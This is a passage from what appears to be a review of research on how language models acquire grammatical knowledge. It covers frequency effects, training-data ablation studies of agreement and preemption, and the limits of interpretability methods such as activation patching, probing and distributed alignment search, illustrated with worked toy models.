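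To test for syntactic structure, they measured the distance between the vectors for each pair of words and compared it with a grammatical distance. For parts of speech, the grammatical distance was 0 if the two words shared a part of speech and 1 otherwise. A positive correlation between the two distances means that words with the same part of speech tend to lie closer together. They made similar comparisons for verb classes and for the grammatical labels in a dictionary.

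In Pythia, the correlations with these syntactic categories peaked at about 15% of training and then settled at a lower level. In OLMo, the correlation with part of speech rose sharply at a similar point but kept growing. The correlations were low throughout, as expected when a single feature such as part of speech describes only a small part of what a word's vector contains.

Word frequency continued to shape the table after that point. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups of 100 and compared the distances between words in each group during training with those in the finished model. The 100 most common words settled fastest, and they were the only group whose final arrangement showed no trace of the random numbers training started from. The second 100 words are also common but still kept some trace, so much rarer words probably keep at least as much.

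Part of the reason is that a token's input embedding receives a training signal only when that token appears in the current batch. A rare word's embedding therefore changes less often, though it moves further each time. Words of similar frequency rank also drew gradually closer together throughout training. After step 20,000, the pairs that moved closest were rare technical nouns and their plurals, so the model was still learning how these forms relate long after the general syntactic pattern had appeared.

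These results support the idea that a general component can receive a weaker signal for rare words. If the embedding of a rare noun still contains random leftovers, the model could make more agreement errors with that noun even though its attention heads treat all nouns alike. This would fit Wei and colleagues' finding that BERT often failed to encode the number of rare verbs. But Papadimitriou and Prince measured distances between words and did not test whether the leftovers affect agreement.

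They also ask whether the design of language models builds in something like the words-and-rules theory, because it gives each word an entry in a table and leaves later components to combine the words. The division is only approximate, since the table also contains grammatical structure, and Houghton and colleagues found that later layers contain a great deal of information about individual words. But a separate row for every token guarantees some item-specific storage, however general the attention heads become.

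Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of frequency and grammatical function. The most common English words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of", which also settled faster than words like "cat". They may settle early because the model sees them so often, or because they have the same grammatical function in almost every sentence. More checkpoints of the same models would not separate these explanations, because "the" is both common and a function word throughout training.

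## Changing the training data and measuring the result

Researchers have to change the training text to separate the effects of frequency and grammatical function. They prepare two versions that differ only in selected sentences, train the same kind of model on each, and compare the models. Random starting weights also make models differ, so researchers usually train several models on each version. If the two groups differ from each other by more than the models within a group do, the altered sentences caused the difference.

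Changing the training data tests most directly whether the data shape a model's grammar. The constructions used to correlate frequency with transfer also differ in other ways, and two checkpoints differ in everything the model read between them. Controlled training rules out most of these alternative explanations, although it does not by itself show which internal parts of the model changed.

Deleting every sentence with a certain construction from the training data also removes the other words in those sentences and leaves the model with less text. Researchers therefore delete the same amount of other text from the comparison dataset, or replace the deleted sentences with unrelated ones.

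### Verbs at chosen frequencies

Wei and colleagues used this design in their 2021 study of BERT. In ordinary text, a verb form that is common overall is usually also common compared with the verb's other form, so error rates on ordinary text could not show which kind of frequency mattered. They chose 60 verbs whose singular and plural forms each occurred at least 10,000 times in Wikipedia, removed every sentence containing them, and put back a set number of those sentences.

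They first trained nine models on texts in which both forms of each verb occurred equally often, from once each for the first model to 10,000 times each for the last. Agreement errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. The training texts differed in size by less than 1%, and the models at the two extremes predicted hidden words in general almost equally well (59.91% and 59.96% correct). The extra errors on rare verbs therefore came from the verbs' frequency, not a worse model.

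To test competition between forms, Wei and colleagues held one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. BERT made more errors on the form held constant when the other became more common.

The two effects seem to have different origins. The extra errors on rare verbs came from BERT failing to encode whether the verb was singular or plural. BERT needed roughly 10 to 100 examples of a verb to learn this, although one sentence such as "All of the dogs dax" is enough in principle to show that "dax" is plural.

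Making the rival form more common did not affect how well BERT encoded the verb's number, but it increased the errors. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT represents the agreement rule but has a stronger bias toward the common form, or does not represent the rule at all. Probes alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The experiment also does not show why frequency helps. A verb that occurs 10,000 times has usually appeared with many more different subjects than one that occurs ten times, and Wei and colleagues did not control for this variety.

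### Removing a rare construction

Later studies tested what a model can learn about a construction that is missing from its training data. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, examined phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in the BabyLM collection, about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained transformers on the full collection and on a version without these examples, which repeated other sentences to keep the number of tokens the same.

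The test consisted of 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable and whose key phrases did not occur in the training text. To pass an item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score was

SLOR = (1/*n*) log [*p*(phrase | preceding words) / *p*ᵤ(phrase)],

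where *n* is the length of the phrase, *p* is the model's probability and *p*ᵤ is the probability based only on how common each token is. Dividing by *p*ᵤ keeps a phrase from scoring badly merely because it contains rare words, and it corrects for changes in word frequency between the two training texts.

| Model | Items passed |
|---|---|
| Trained on all of BabyLM | about 70% |
| Trained without the construction | 47% |
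| Trained with "five beautiful a days" in its place | about 43% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78% |
| Llama 2 7B | 83% |
| Models that predict from the previous one or three words | 0% |

Misra and Mahowald put chance performance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four independent coin tosses. This is too low, because all four comparisons involve the same correct phrase. If a model ranked the five phrases at random, the correct one would come first 20% of the time. The model that never saw the construction still did far better than 20%.

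Something else in the text must have supported the construction. Models trained on the scrambled order "five beautiful a days" passed only 37% of the equivalent items for that order, although their training text contained thousands of examples of it. They did better on the real construction, which no longer appeared in that text. A few undetected examples are unlikely to explain this. Misra and Mahowald simulated imperfect detection by leaving 300 scrambled phrases in the text, and their conclusions did not change.

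The researchers then removed related constructions as well, to find out where the models' knowledge came from. One was a plural measure phrase with a singular verb, as in "a few days is all we need". Without such sentences, unseen phrases like "a beautiful five days" became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing the same amount of unrelated text reduced their likelihood much less. The related constructions mattered mainly for models trained without direct examples.

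Models also generalised better when they saw the construction with many different adjectives, numerals and nouns than when they saw a few combinations repeatedly. This result fits the usage-based view that a pattern becomes productive when learners meet it with many different words. It also suggests that some of the benefit Wei and colleagues found for frequent verbs may come from variety, although the two studies examined different kinds of knowledge.

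A learner that stored each construction separately could not have passed nearly half of these items. Misra and Mahowald point out that their results fit both theories that link constructions and theories that derive rare structures from common ones. The experiment measured only outputs, so the two constructions could share a component or use separate components that learned similar things.

In a related 2025 study, *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences in Language Models*, Qing Yao, Kanishka Misra and others looked at how models choose between "gave John the cake" and "gave the cake to John". They found that a model's preference depends partly on examples of the two patterns and partly on statistical regularities elsewhere in the training text. This is harder to reconcile with an isolated store for each verb than with knowledge that builds on similar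 constructions.

### Two studies of what models avoid saying

These removal studies concern evidence that encourages a model to accept a pattern. Learners also need evidence against patterns, because "Mom laughed the baby" is wrong even though "Dad boiled the water" is fine. One proposed source is statistical preemption, in which hearing "made the baby laugh" counts against "laughed the baby", just as hearing "went" counts against "goed". Under a competing proposal, entrenchment, every use of "laugh" counts against uses the learner has never heard, even if their meanings differ.

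Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, report causal evidence for preemption. They compared sentences such as "She donated the books to the library" with the less conventional "She donated the library the books", using the difference

ΔS = S(unconventional) − S(conventional),

where S is the average surprisal per word in bits. In 14 existing models, ΔS was larger for verbs with a strong preference for one pattern. In LLaMA-2 7B, it averaged 2.41 for these verbs and 0.33 for verbs that allow both patterns, and its correlation with human judgments was 0.79. It was also larger for verbs with one dominant rival construction than for equally common verbs without one (2.36 against 0.91), which entrenchment alone would not predict.

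To test for a cause, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, training the finished model a little further. They used 20 verbs that occur in the "donate" pattern. For ten of them, they changed how often each pattern appeared in 5,000 constructed sentences. The other ten were controls. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

| Fine-tuning sentences | Average change in ΔS |
|---|---|
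| Conventional pattern three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both patterns equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unconventional pattern three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Control verbs | +0.03 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that tripling the conventional pattern had a larger effect than tripling the unconventional one. They take this to suggest that an established form inhibits competing forms. But they acknowledge that GPT-2 had already learned to prefer the conventional pattern, so further training in that direction may have been easier.

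The order of the two negative effects is also puzzling, and preemption does not obviously explain it. Suppose a verb appears 70 times in the conventional pattern and 30 times in the unconventional one. Tripling the 30 to 90 makes the unconventional pattern more common. This should reduce ΔS more than making the two counts equal, but it reduced ΔS less.

Bonial and colleagues concluded that models do not preempt, but they used a different task and trained no models. They had existing models choose between two sentences, such as "the asleep cat purred" and "the cat that was asleep purred". They compared adjectives like "asleep" with near-synonyms like "sleeping", then replaced both with invented words such as "asneld" and "blelming". The table shows how often people and two of the models put each kind of adjective before the noun.

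| | People | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asleep" and similar words | 20% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Their near-synonyms | 78% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Invented words like "asneld" | 62% | 75% | 80% |
| Invented words like "blelming" | 88% | 65% | 85% |

Both models followed the restriction with real words. With invented words, people still followed it to some extent, but GPT-5.4 tended to do the opposite and GPT-4o-mini showed a difference of only two items out of 40. When asked, the models could sort the invented adjectives into the two classes almost perfectly, so the failure was not due to an inability to recognize the classes.

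The comparison with people is imperfect because the human figures come from an earlier experiment by Boyd and Goldberg in which people produced sentences, while these models chose between written ones. For two other models, Bonial and colleagues measured surprisal instead of asking a direct question. On real words, both models nearly always favoured the version with "that was", whichever adjective it contained, because the extra words make the adjective easier to predict. These models also disfavoured "the asleep cat", but this showed only in the size of the surprisal differences.

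The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest:

| | Guo and colleagues | Bonial and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to training | Further training of GPT-2 | None |
| Words | Familiar verbs | Familiar and invented words |
| Evidence about the tested word | Many examples in at least one pattern | None for invented words |
| Main result | Preferences follow the frequency of the patterns | Restrictions do not extend to invented adjectives |
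| Main confound | The measure includes the pattern that became more frequent | People and models did different tasks |

A model that learned restrictions one word at a time would produce both results. It would adjust its preference for "donate" after more examples and have no restriction for "asneld". Bonial and colleagues make a similar point about experiments by Misra and Kim, whose models correctly predicted how new verbs would behave. Those models had already seen each new verb in one of the two patterns, whereas Bonial and colleagues gave no such example.

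The failure with invented words was also only partial. GPT-4o-mini chose "blesped her sister the document" 35% of the time when the context established that the invented verb meant something like "sell", but only 12.5% of the time when it meant something like "transport", in line with English usage. Bonial and colleagues do not count this as preemption, because the verb's meaning might explain the restriction. But it shows that at least one model can extend a restriction to a new word when the word's meaning provides a clue.

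### Removing the evidence for preemption

Neither study shows how a model acquires a restriction. In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) trained models from scratch on CHILDES, a collection of conversations between children and caregivers that contains about 26 million words of English. They studied six verbs that normally take no object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile".

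"Laugh" occurs 1,781 times as a verb in this text, including 99 times in sentences like "She made me laugh". Wang and colleagues made one version of the text without those 99 sentences and another without 99 other uses of "laugh", so the verb is equally frequent in both and only the preempting evidence differs. They did the same for each verb and trained five 115-million-parameter transformers on each version.

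If models learn by preemption, removing "made me laugh" from the training data should make "Tommy laughed me" more likely. For most of the verbs, the equivalent sentence became less likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treat the two constructions as similar rather than competing. Many verbs occur in both, as in "boiled the water" and "got the water to boil", so training on "made me laugh" may make "laughed me" more likely.

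They also measured the models before and after each batch of training text that contained such a sentence. The losses on "made Mary laugh" and "laughed Mary" tended to rise and fall together, whereas preemption predicts that one rises as the other falls. This is weaker evidence than the removal experiment because the two test sentences share most of their words, and each batch contained about 8,000 tokens of other text that could have affected both.

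Unlike in the single-verb experiment, removing sentences like "made me laugh" for every verb at once, 7,452 uses in all, made sentences like "Tommy laughed me" slightly more likely than removing as many other verb uses did, as preemption predicts. One explanation is that the models no longer had any sentences from which to learn that the two constructions are related. But Wang and colleagues found a similar effect for most of the verbs when they removed these uses only for verbs that take no object and kept sentences like "got the water to boil". The models therefore seem to learn some of the restriction on verbs such as "sleep" from how similar verbs behave. "Laugh" was an exception, since removing these uses made "Tommy laughed me" less likely, as in the single-verb experiment.

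This result fits neither account neatly. Usage-based linguists normally say that speakers learn preemption verb by verb, but the models showed no sign of that. A fixed rule against giving such verbs an object would not explain why the restriction weakens when sentences with other verbs are removed from the training data. The models appear to have learned something general from usage, though the effect was small.

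The study also shows a flaw in the fine-tuning evidence. ΔS is the surprisal of the unconventional sentence minus that of the conventional one, so it can rise even if the model learns nothing against the unconventional sentence. Suppose the conventional sentence has a surprisal of 5 bits per word and the unconventional one 6, which gives a ΔS of 1. If more examples lower the conventional sentence's surprisal to 4.3 and leave the other unchanged, ΔS rises to 1.7. When Wang and colleagues applied this measure to their own models, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" seemed to show preemption, but the apparent effect came from the conventional sentence becoming more likely.

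Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning result shows that GPT-2's relative preference between the two patterns follows their frequency, but it doesn't show that the common pattern suppresses the rarer one. Reporting each pattern's surprisal separately would help settle whether it does.

Wang and colleagues' results are limited because they tested one kind of overgeneralization in small models, and there was very little evidence to remove for some verbs (only 15 sentences for "smile"). In the main experiment, they reduced "laughed" and "laughing" to "laugh" so that the model could combine evidence from all forms. When they kept the original forms, the results for "sneeze" and "smile" reversed.

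They suggest that models might show preemption if training included information about meaning, since preemption requires a learner to notice that another sentence would have expressed the same thing. They cite work by Yedetore and Kim, whose transformers were more likely to generalise by hierarchical structure when training included representations of sentence meaning. A model may therefore learn different things from the same sentences depending on what other information it receives with them.

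### Training on part of a grammar first

Researchers can also change the order of the training data. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) uses artificial grammars, for which the researchers know every rule and its probability. In one rule set, the symbol L becomes "a L b" with probability 0.6 and "c" with probability 0.4, which generates strings such as "c", "acb" and "aacbb". The strings that one such symbol can generate form a subgrammar.

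They proved that a model's total error is the sum of its errors on the subgrammars. If each string comes from one subgrammar, and the model treats each subgrammar the same way wherever it occurs, the equation is

D = Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* D*ᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of subgrammar *i* and D*ᵢ* measures how far the model's predictions for it are from the true probabilities. With an error of 0.5, a subgrammar that appears 40% of the time adds 0.2 to the total, and one that appears 1% of the time adds 0.005. Training gains more from improving the common one, which is a simple reason to expect effects of frequency.

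Small transformers improved on all the subgrammars in parallel. But in the experiment where each string came from one of three subgrammars, the three had similar probabilities (0.3, 0.3 and 0.4), so the result does not show how the models would learn a rare subgrammar.

Treating a subgrammar the same way everywhere is close to what the modular account means by generality, although this condition concerns only a model's predictions. Schulz and colleagues tested it with nested brackets. A small transformer stayed accurate after a long series of shallow brackets, but its errors grew as the nesting deepened, even though the correct next-symbol probabilities were the same in all these cases. Deep nesting was also rare in training. Each further level had a probability of 0.8, so only about 1% of bracketed strings went 20 levels further. The model may have had trouble with depth itself or with strings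 unlike those it had seen.

To test the effect of order, they trained 30 transformers on a whole grammar resembling Python code and another 30 on a subgrammar first. Both groups trained for the same total time. They then measured how similarly any two models in a group represented the same tokens, using centered kernel alignment:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y hold the two models' activations, one row per token, after subtracting each column's average. The result is 1 if both models arrange the tokens in the same way, even if different neurons do the work. These are the averages for two-layer models, with 20 rounds of training on the subgrammar in the second group:

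| Activations and test strings | Whole grammar only | Subgrammar first |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, whole grammar | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| Attention, subgrammar | 0.288 | 0.348 |
| MLP, whole grammar | 0.535 | 0.511 |
| MLP, subgrammar | 0.558 | 0.544 |

Early training on the subgrammar had a lasting effect on the attention layers, which became more alike across models. The MLP layers became slightly less alike. The early training also lowered the final error in very small models, but not in models with four layers.

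A second comparison, of attention activations for different kinds of strings within each model, is more relevant because similarity between models is not evidence of modules within them. After early training on the subgrammar, activations were more similar among strings made only of the subgrammar (an average cosine similarity of 0.74 instead of 0.66) and among strings without it (0.88 instead of 0.84), while the two kinds were less similar to each other. The early training therefore made the models distinguish this part of the grammar more sharply.

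A model can distinguish two kinds of strings and still process them with the same heads. Schulz and colleagues did not study whether particular layers or heads correspond to particular subgrammars. Their comparison also changed the training strings as well as their order, since the second group saw additional strings from the subgrammar and fewer from the whole grammar. Training a third group on the second group's strings in mixed order would isolate the effect of learning the subgrammar first.

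### Combining controlled data with internal intervention

Misra and Mahowald, Guo et al., Bonial et al., and Wang et al. measured only what their models predicted or chose. Wei et al. and Schulz et al. also examined activations but did not alter them to see how the output would change. Guo et al. name such internal interventions as the next step for their question.

A suitable experiment would extend Wei and colleagues' design to nouns. Researchers would train several models in which chosen nouns occur 10, 100 or 10,000 times in the training data. They would rotate the nouns so that each is rare in some models and common in others, which would rule out meaning and spelling as causes of any difference between rare and common nouns. They would also keep the variety of surrounding sentences as constant as possible, to separate the effect of frequency from that of variety.

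Researchers would use activation patching with a separate set of nouns to find the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb. They would have to repeat this search for every model, because training may put the heads in different places.

In the main test, the researchers would take sentences with the rare nouns, set the number signal at the noun to the strength it normally has for a common noun, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They would then measure how much the heads contribute to the choice of verb. If the contribution rose to its normal level, the heads would work the same way for rare and common nouns, and frequency would have affected only the noun's representation. If it stayed low, the heads themselves would depend on the word, as the usage-based account predicts.

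Researchers could use the same models to test Wei and colleagues' two explanations for competition between verb forms. They would vary the frequency of "combat" while holding that of "combats" constant, and measure the heads' contribution after a singular subject. If the contribution stayed the same while errors increased, BERT's rule would be intact but outweighed by the preference for "combat". If the contribution shrank, the data would have weakened the component that applies the rule.

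For "a beautiful five days", researchers would start with a model whose training data excluded the construction, find the components it uses for "a few days is", and switch them off. If the model then lost its preference for "a beautiful five days" but kept unrelated abilities, the two constructions would share a component. Repeating the test on models whose training data included a hundred or a thousand examples of the construction would show whether those examples strengthen the shared component or lead the model to develop a separate one.

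## Which methods can tell the two accounts apart

Intervening on a model's internals helps only if researchers can interpret the results. Several of the methods described so far give the same result whether all words share one component or the model stores each word separately. A small invented example shows which ones.

### Two invented models of four nouns

As an illustration, two models simpler than any real language model choose between singular and plural verbs after four nouns. Each subtracts the singular verb's score from the plural verb's score. In both models, the difference is +4 after every plural noun and −4 after every singular noun, so their outputs on these nouns cannot distinguish them.

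Model A stores grammatical number along one direction that all four nouns share. The state is 1 along this direction for a plural noun and −1 for a singular noun, and the readout multiplies this value by 4. Model B gives each noun its own direction, at right angles to the others. Noun 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0) in the plural and (−1, 0, 0, 0) in the singular, noun 2 is (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0), and so on. The readout adds the four coordinates and multiplies the sum by 4.

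Model A has the shared component that the modular account predicts, while Model B keeps a separate record of each noun, as in the strictest usage-based account. The nouns don't differ in frequency in either model, so the case concerns only whether words share a component.

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a singular noun and replaces its state with the state for the same noun in the plural. For noun 2 in Model B, (0, −1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and the score becomes 4 × 1 = +4. In Model A, −1 becomes 1, and the score also becomes +4. Patching the whole state this way produces the plural score in both models, so it cannot tell them apart.

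The researcher could instead use DAS to fit a single direction on noun 1 and then try it on noun 2. In Model A, the only direction that separates singular from plural is the shared one, so the swap takes noun 2 to +4. In Model B, the result depends on which direction the fitting finds. For a direction **a** = (*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄), the swap adds 2*aₖ***a** to the state of noun *k*, so the new score is

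4 × (−1 + 2*aₖS*), where *S* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄.

| Direction in Model B | *S* | New score for noun 1 | New score for noun 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun 1's own: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 × (−1 + 2 × 1 × 1) = +4 | 4 × (−1 + 2 × 0 × 1) = −4 |
| Largest effect on noun 1: (0.866, 0.289, 0.289, 0.289) | 1.732 | 4 × (−1 + 2 × 0.866 × 1.732) = +8 | 4 × (−1 + 2 × 0.289 × 1.732) = 0 |
| Equal weights: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 4 × (−1 + 2 × 0.5 × 2) = +4 | 4 × (−1 + 2 × 0.5 × 2) = +4 |

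Noun 1's own direction and the equal-weights direction both give noun 1 the score of a real plural, so the data from noun 1 cannot be used to tell them apart. However, only one of them also makes noun 2 plural.

DAS tends towards the direction with the largest total effect, because its training rewards this. This direction raises noun 1's score to +8, which Model B never produces on its own. It also moves noun 2's score halfway, from −4 to 0. That halfway shift is not evidence of partial sharing, because in any model built like Model B, this direction moves the score of every noun left out of the fitting to 0, however many nouns the model has and however many the researcher used.

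Transfer in a real model is therefore more convincing evidence of a shared mechanism if it exceeds one half. A version of Model B with seven constructions instead of four nouns would lose about half of the effect on a construction left out of training. In Boguraev and colleagues' filler-gap study, the effect on a left-out construction was about 7% smaller at the verb and 50% smaller at the filler. Pythia is not built like Model B, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the verb results are much stronger evidence than the filler results.

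Probes have a similar weakness. In Model B, a probe fitted on all four nouns can give the four numbers equal weight and classify every noun correctly, just as a probe would in Model A. If the Model B probe is fitted only on noun 1, it learns to use the first number. That number is 0 for noun 2 in both singular and plural, so the probe can only guess. In Model A, a probe fitted only on noun 1 also classifies noun 2 correctly. A probe can therefore separate the models only if the researcher tests it on nouns left out of the fitting.

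Decomposing the states into word, category and interaction effects separates the two models. In both, a noun's singular and plural states average to zero, so there is no word effect. In Model A, the category effect is the whole state, or 100%. In Model B, the category effect of the plural is the average of the four plural states, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), with a squared length of 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The interaction for noun 1 in the plural is the remainder, (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), with a squared length of 0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625 = 0.75. The category effect therefore accounts for 25% of the state's squared length and the interaction for 75%.

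The category share in Model B is one divided by the number of nouns, so it shrinks as nouns are added. For the 78 words that Houghton and colleagues compared as nouns and verbs, it would be about 1%. In their Pythia models, the category effect was at least a quarter of the category effect and interaction combined, so those models don't store the noun-verb difference on an unrelated direction for each word.

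### One network, two correct descriptions

Model B is less clearly item-specific than it looks. Its readout just adds the four numbers, so it responds only to the equal-weights direction. Every plural noun has a value of 0.5 along this direction, and every singular noun has a value of −0.5. It is therefore correct to say that Model B stores number separately for each noun, and also correct to say that it stores number on one shared direction, along with word-specific detail that has no effect.

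The interaction makes up 75% of the state, but its four numbers add up to zero, so it adds nothing to the original readout's score. A different readout could give the same scores of +4 and −4 but depend on the interaction, for example by taking whichever of the state's four numbers is furthest from zero and multiplying it by 4. Subtracting the interaction from the state for noun 1 in the plural leaves (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The original readout's score stays at +4, while the new one's drops to +1. Removing the interaction therefore shows whether a model uses its word-specific detail.

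In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough that researchers can list every possible circuit in it.

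Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. When they interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also chose two algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. In each case, swapping the matching activations changed the network's output exactly as expected from the algorithm.

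The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. This is mildly encouraging for research on language models, which have to use their components for many tasks. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large transformers may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears should show why. The 2026 paper *Tracking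 Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also notes that an algorithm can be matched to a network in more than one way.

For grammar, this makes low overlap between circuits hard to interpret. If several circuits are sufficient for agreement, searches on statements and questions may find different ones even if the model handles both the same way. Researchers can check for this by running two searches on different sentences of the same construction. If those two circuits overlap by only 30%, an overlap of 25% between constructions doesn't indicate separate mechanisms. Kryvosheieva and colleagues made this kind of comparison for individual units.

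One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what a model will do and lets people control it. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct a model's verbs, but it is less helpful here, because a shared component and a set of word-specific ones can predict the same behaviour for familiar words. Telling them apart requires cases where their predictions differ, such as new words or selective damage.

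### Directions that a model does not use

In 2023, researchers found that intervening along a trained direction could change a model's output as expected, even in a component that normally contributes little to the task. In their task, GPT-2 small reads an unfinished sentence that first mentions Mary and John together and then breaks off just before naming the person to whom John gave something. The model should predict "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability mainly to attention heads and found that the MLP block in layer 8 contributed almost nothing.

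In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used DAS to search that MLP block for a direction that encodes which name came first. They measured how much each swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference disappeared.

| What they swapped | In the layer 8 MLP block | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
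| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

Swapping a single direction in the MLP block had a large effect, but swapping all of the block's activations slightly strengthened the correct answer. The block's output weights cancel part of that direction, so that part cannot reach any later layer. If the rest of the direction carried the information, removing the cancelled part should have made no difference, but most of the effect disappeared.

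A network with three hidden units shows how this is possible. For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals *x*. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always 0, so neither contributes to the output in normal use. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3. Swapping in the source's value along the direction that weights the first two units equally changes the base's units from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as it would be for the source input. The swap has this effect because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and the swap carries part of that difference into the second unit, which is connected to the output.

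The direction with the largest effect in Model B is found in much the same way. Noun 1's own direction best separates its singular from its plural, and the equal-weights direction has the strongest effect on the score. Adding the two gives (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and scaling this to length 1 gives (0.866, 0.289, 0.289, 0.289).

Makelov and colleagues always tested their directions in GPT-2 on sentences with different names, objects, places and templates from those in training, but this did not expose the problem. When they replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers as a control, they could still find a direction there, and its effect was even stronger. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the block has learned.

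Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, because a different choice of axes makes the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a similar change would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues considered a less natural way to divide the model.

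They recommended searching in the residual stream, where nothing earlier in the model can bypass the swap at that position. The direction they found there kept most of its effect after they removed its disconnected part, and its effect was close to that of swapping everything. Boguraev and colleagues also searched the residual stream in their filler-gap experiments, so the original form of the problem is less of a concern for their results.

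### Maps that can fit anything

The general form of DAS applies a reversible map to the base and source states, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and then reverses the map. In ordinary DAS, the map only rotates the state so that one axis lines up with the learned direction, but a more flexible map can also bend and stretch the space.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between algorithm and network is unrestricted, any algorithm can fit any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different states in every layer. It also assumes that for each possible answer, every layer has a state that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

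Much of the result follows from the assumption that every sentence has its own state. A complicated enough map can then identify both sentences from their states and produce a state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm would give after the swap. Because the map itself computes that answer, we learn nothing from a perfect fit about how the network does the task.

They confirmed this on a task much like GPT-2's, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They counted a swap as successful if the model then gave the answer the algorithm predicted. With a flexible map, all swaps succeeded even in models with random weights, which could not do the task. The map also worked on the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. In Pythia 410M, which began to learn the task around step 3,000, nearly all swaps succeeded with an eight-layer flexible map at every checkpoint,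 including the first.

Linear maps had this problem to a lesser degree. Their success followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Restricting the map therefore makes the result more informative, and the grammar studies that used DAS did so. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and these maps sometimes succeeded more often than the model itself.

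*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a practical reason for the restriction. If a linear formula can extract information from a state, a later part of the system can probably extract it too. The paper also notes that researchers had found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks but knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable this way. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

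Using only linear methods could also favour the modular account. If a model stored general information linearly and word-specific information in a more complicated form, linear methods would find only the general information. A linear result can therefore show that words share something without ruling out that the model also stores word-specific information.

The flexible map also succeeded much less often when the names in the test set differed from those in the training set. A map that has memorised its training examples would be expected to do worse on new words. But an ordinary direction would also do worse on them if the model itself stored each word separately, as noun 1's own direction does in Model B.

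A direction that fails on new words may therefore reflect either word-specific storage or a poor fit. Kumon and Yanaka's DAS directions failed on a new vocabulary while their patching results held up, which suggests that the fitting was at fault. Researchers can test this with a positive control by running the same procedure on a model built to treat all words alike. If the direction also fails on new words in the control model, the procedure needs more training words. If it transfers in the control model but not in the language model, the failure is evidence of word-specific storage.

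### Linking two unrelated features

Even a linear map can produce a misleading result in the residual stream. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how DAS can connect two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal operation, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. Two of the paper's co-authors, Boguraev and Mahowald, used DAS in the filler-gap studies.

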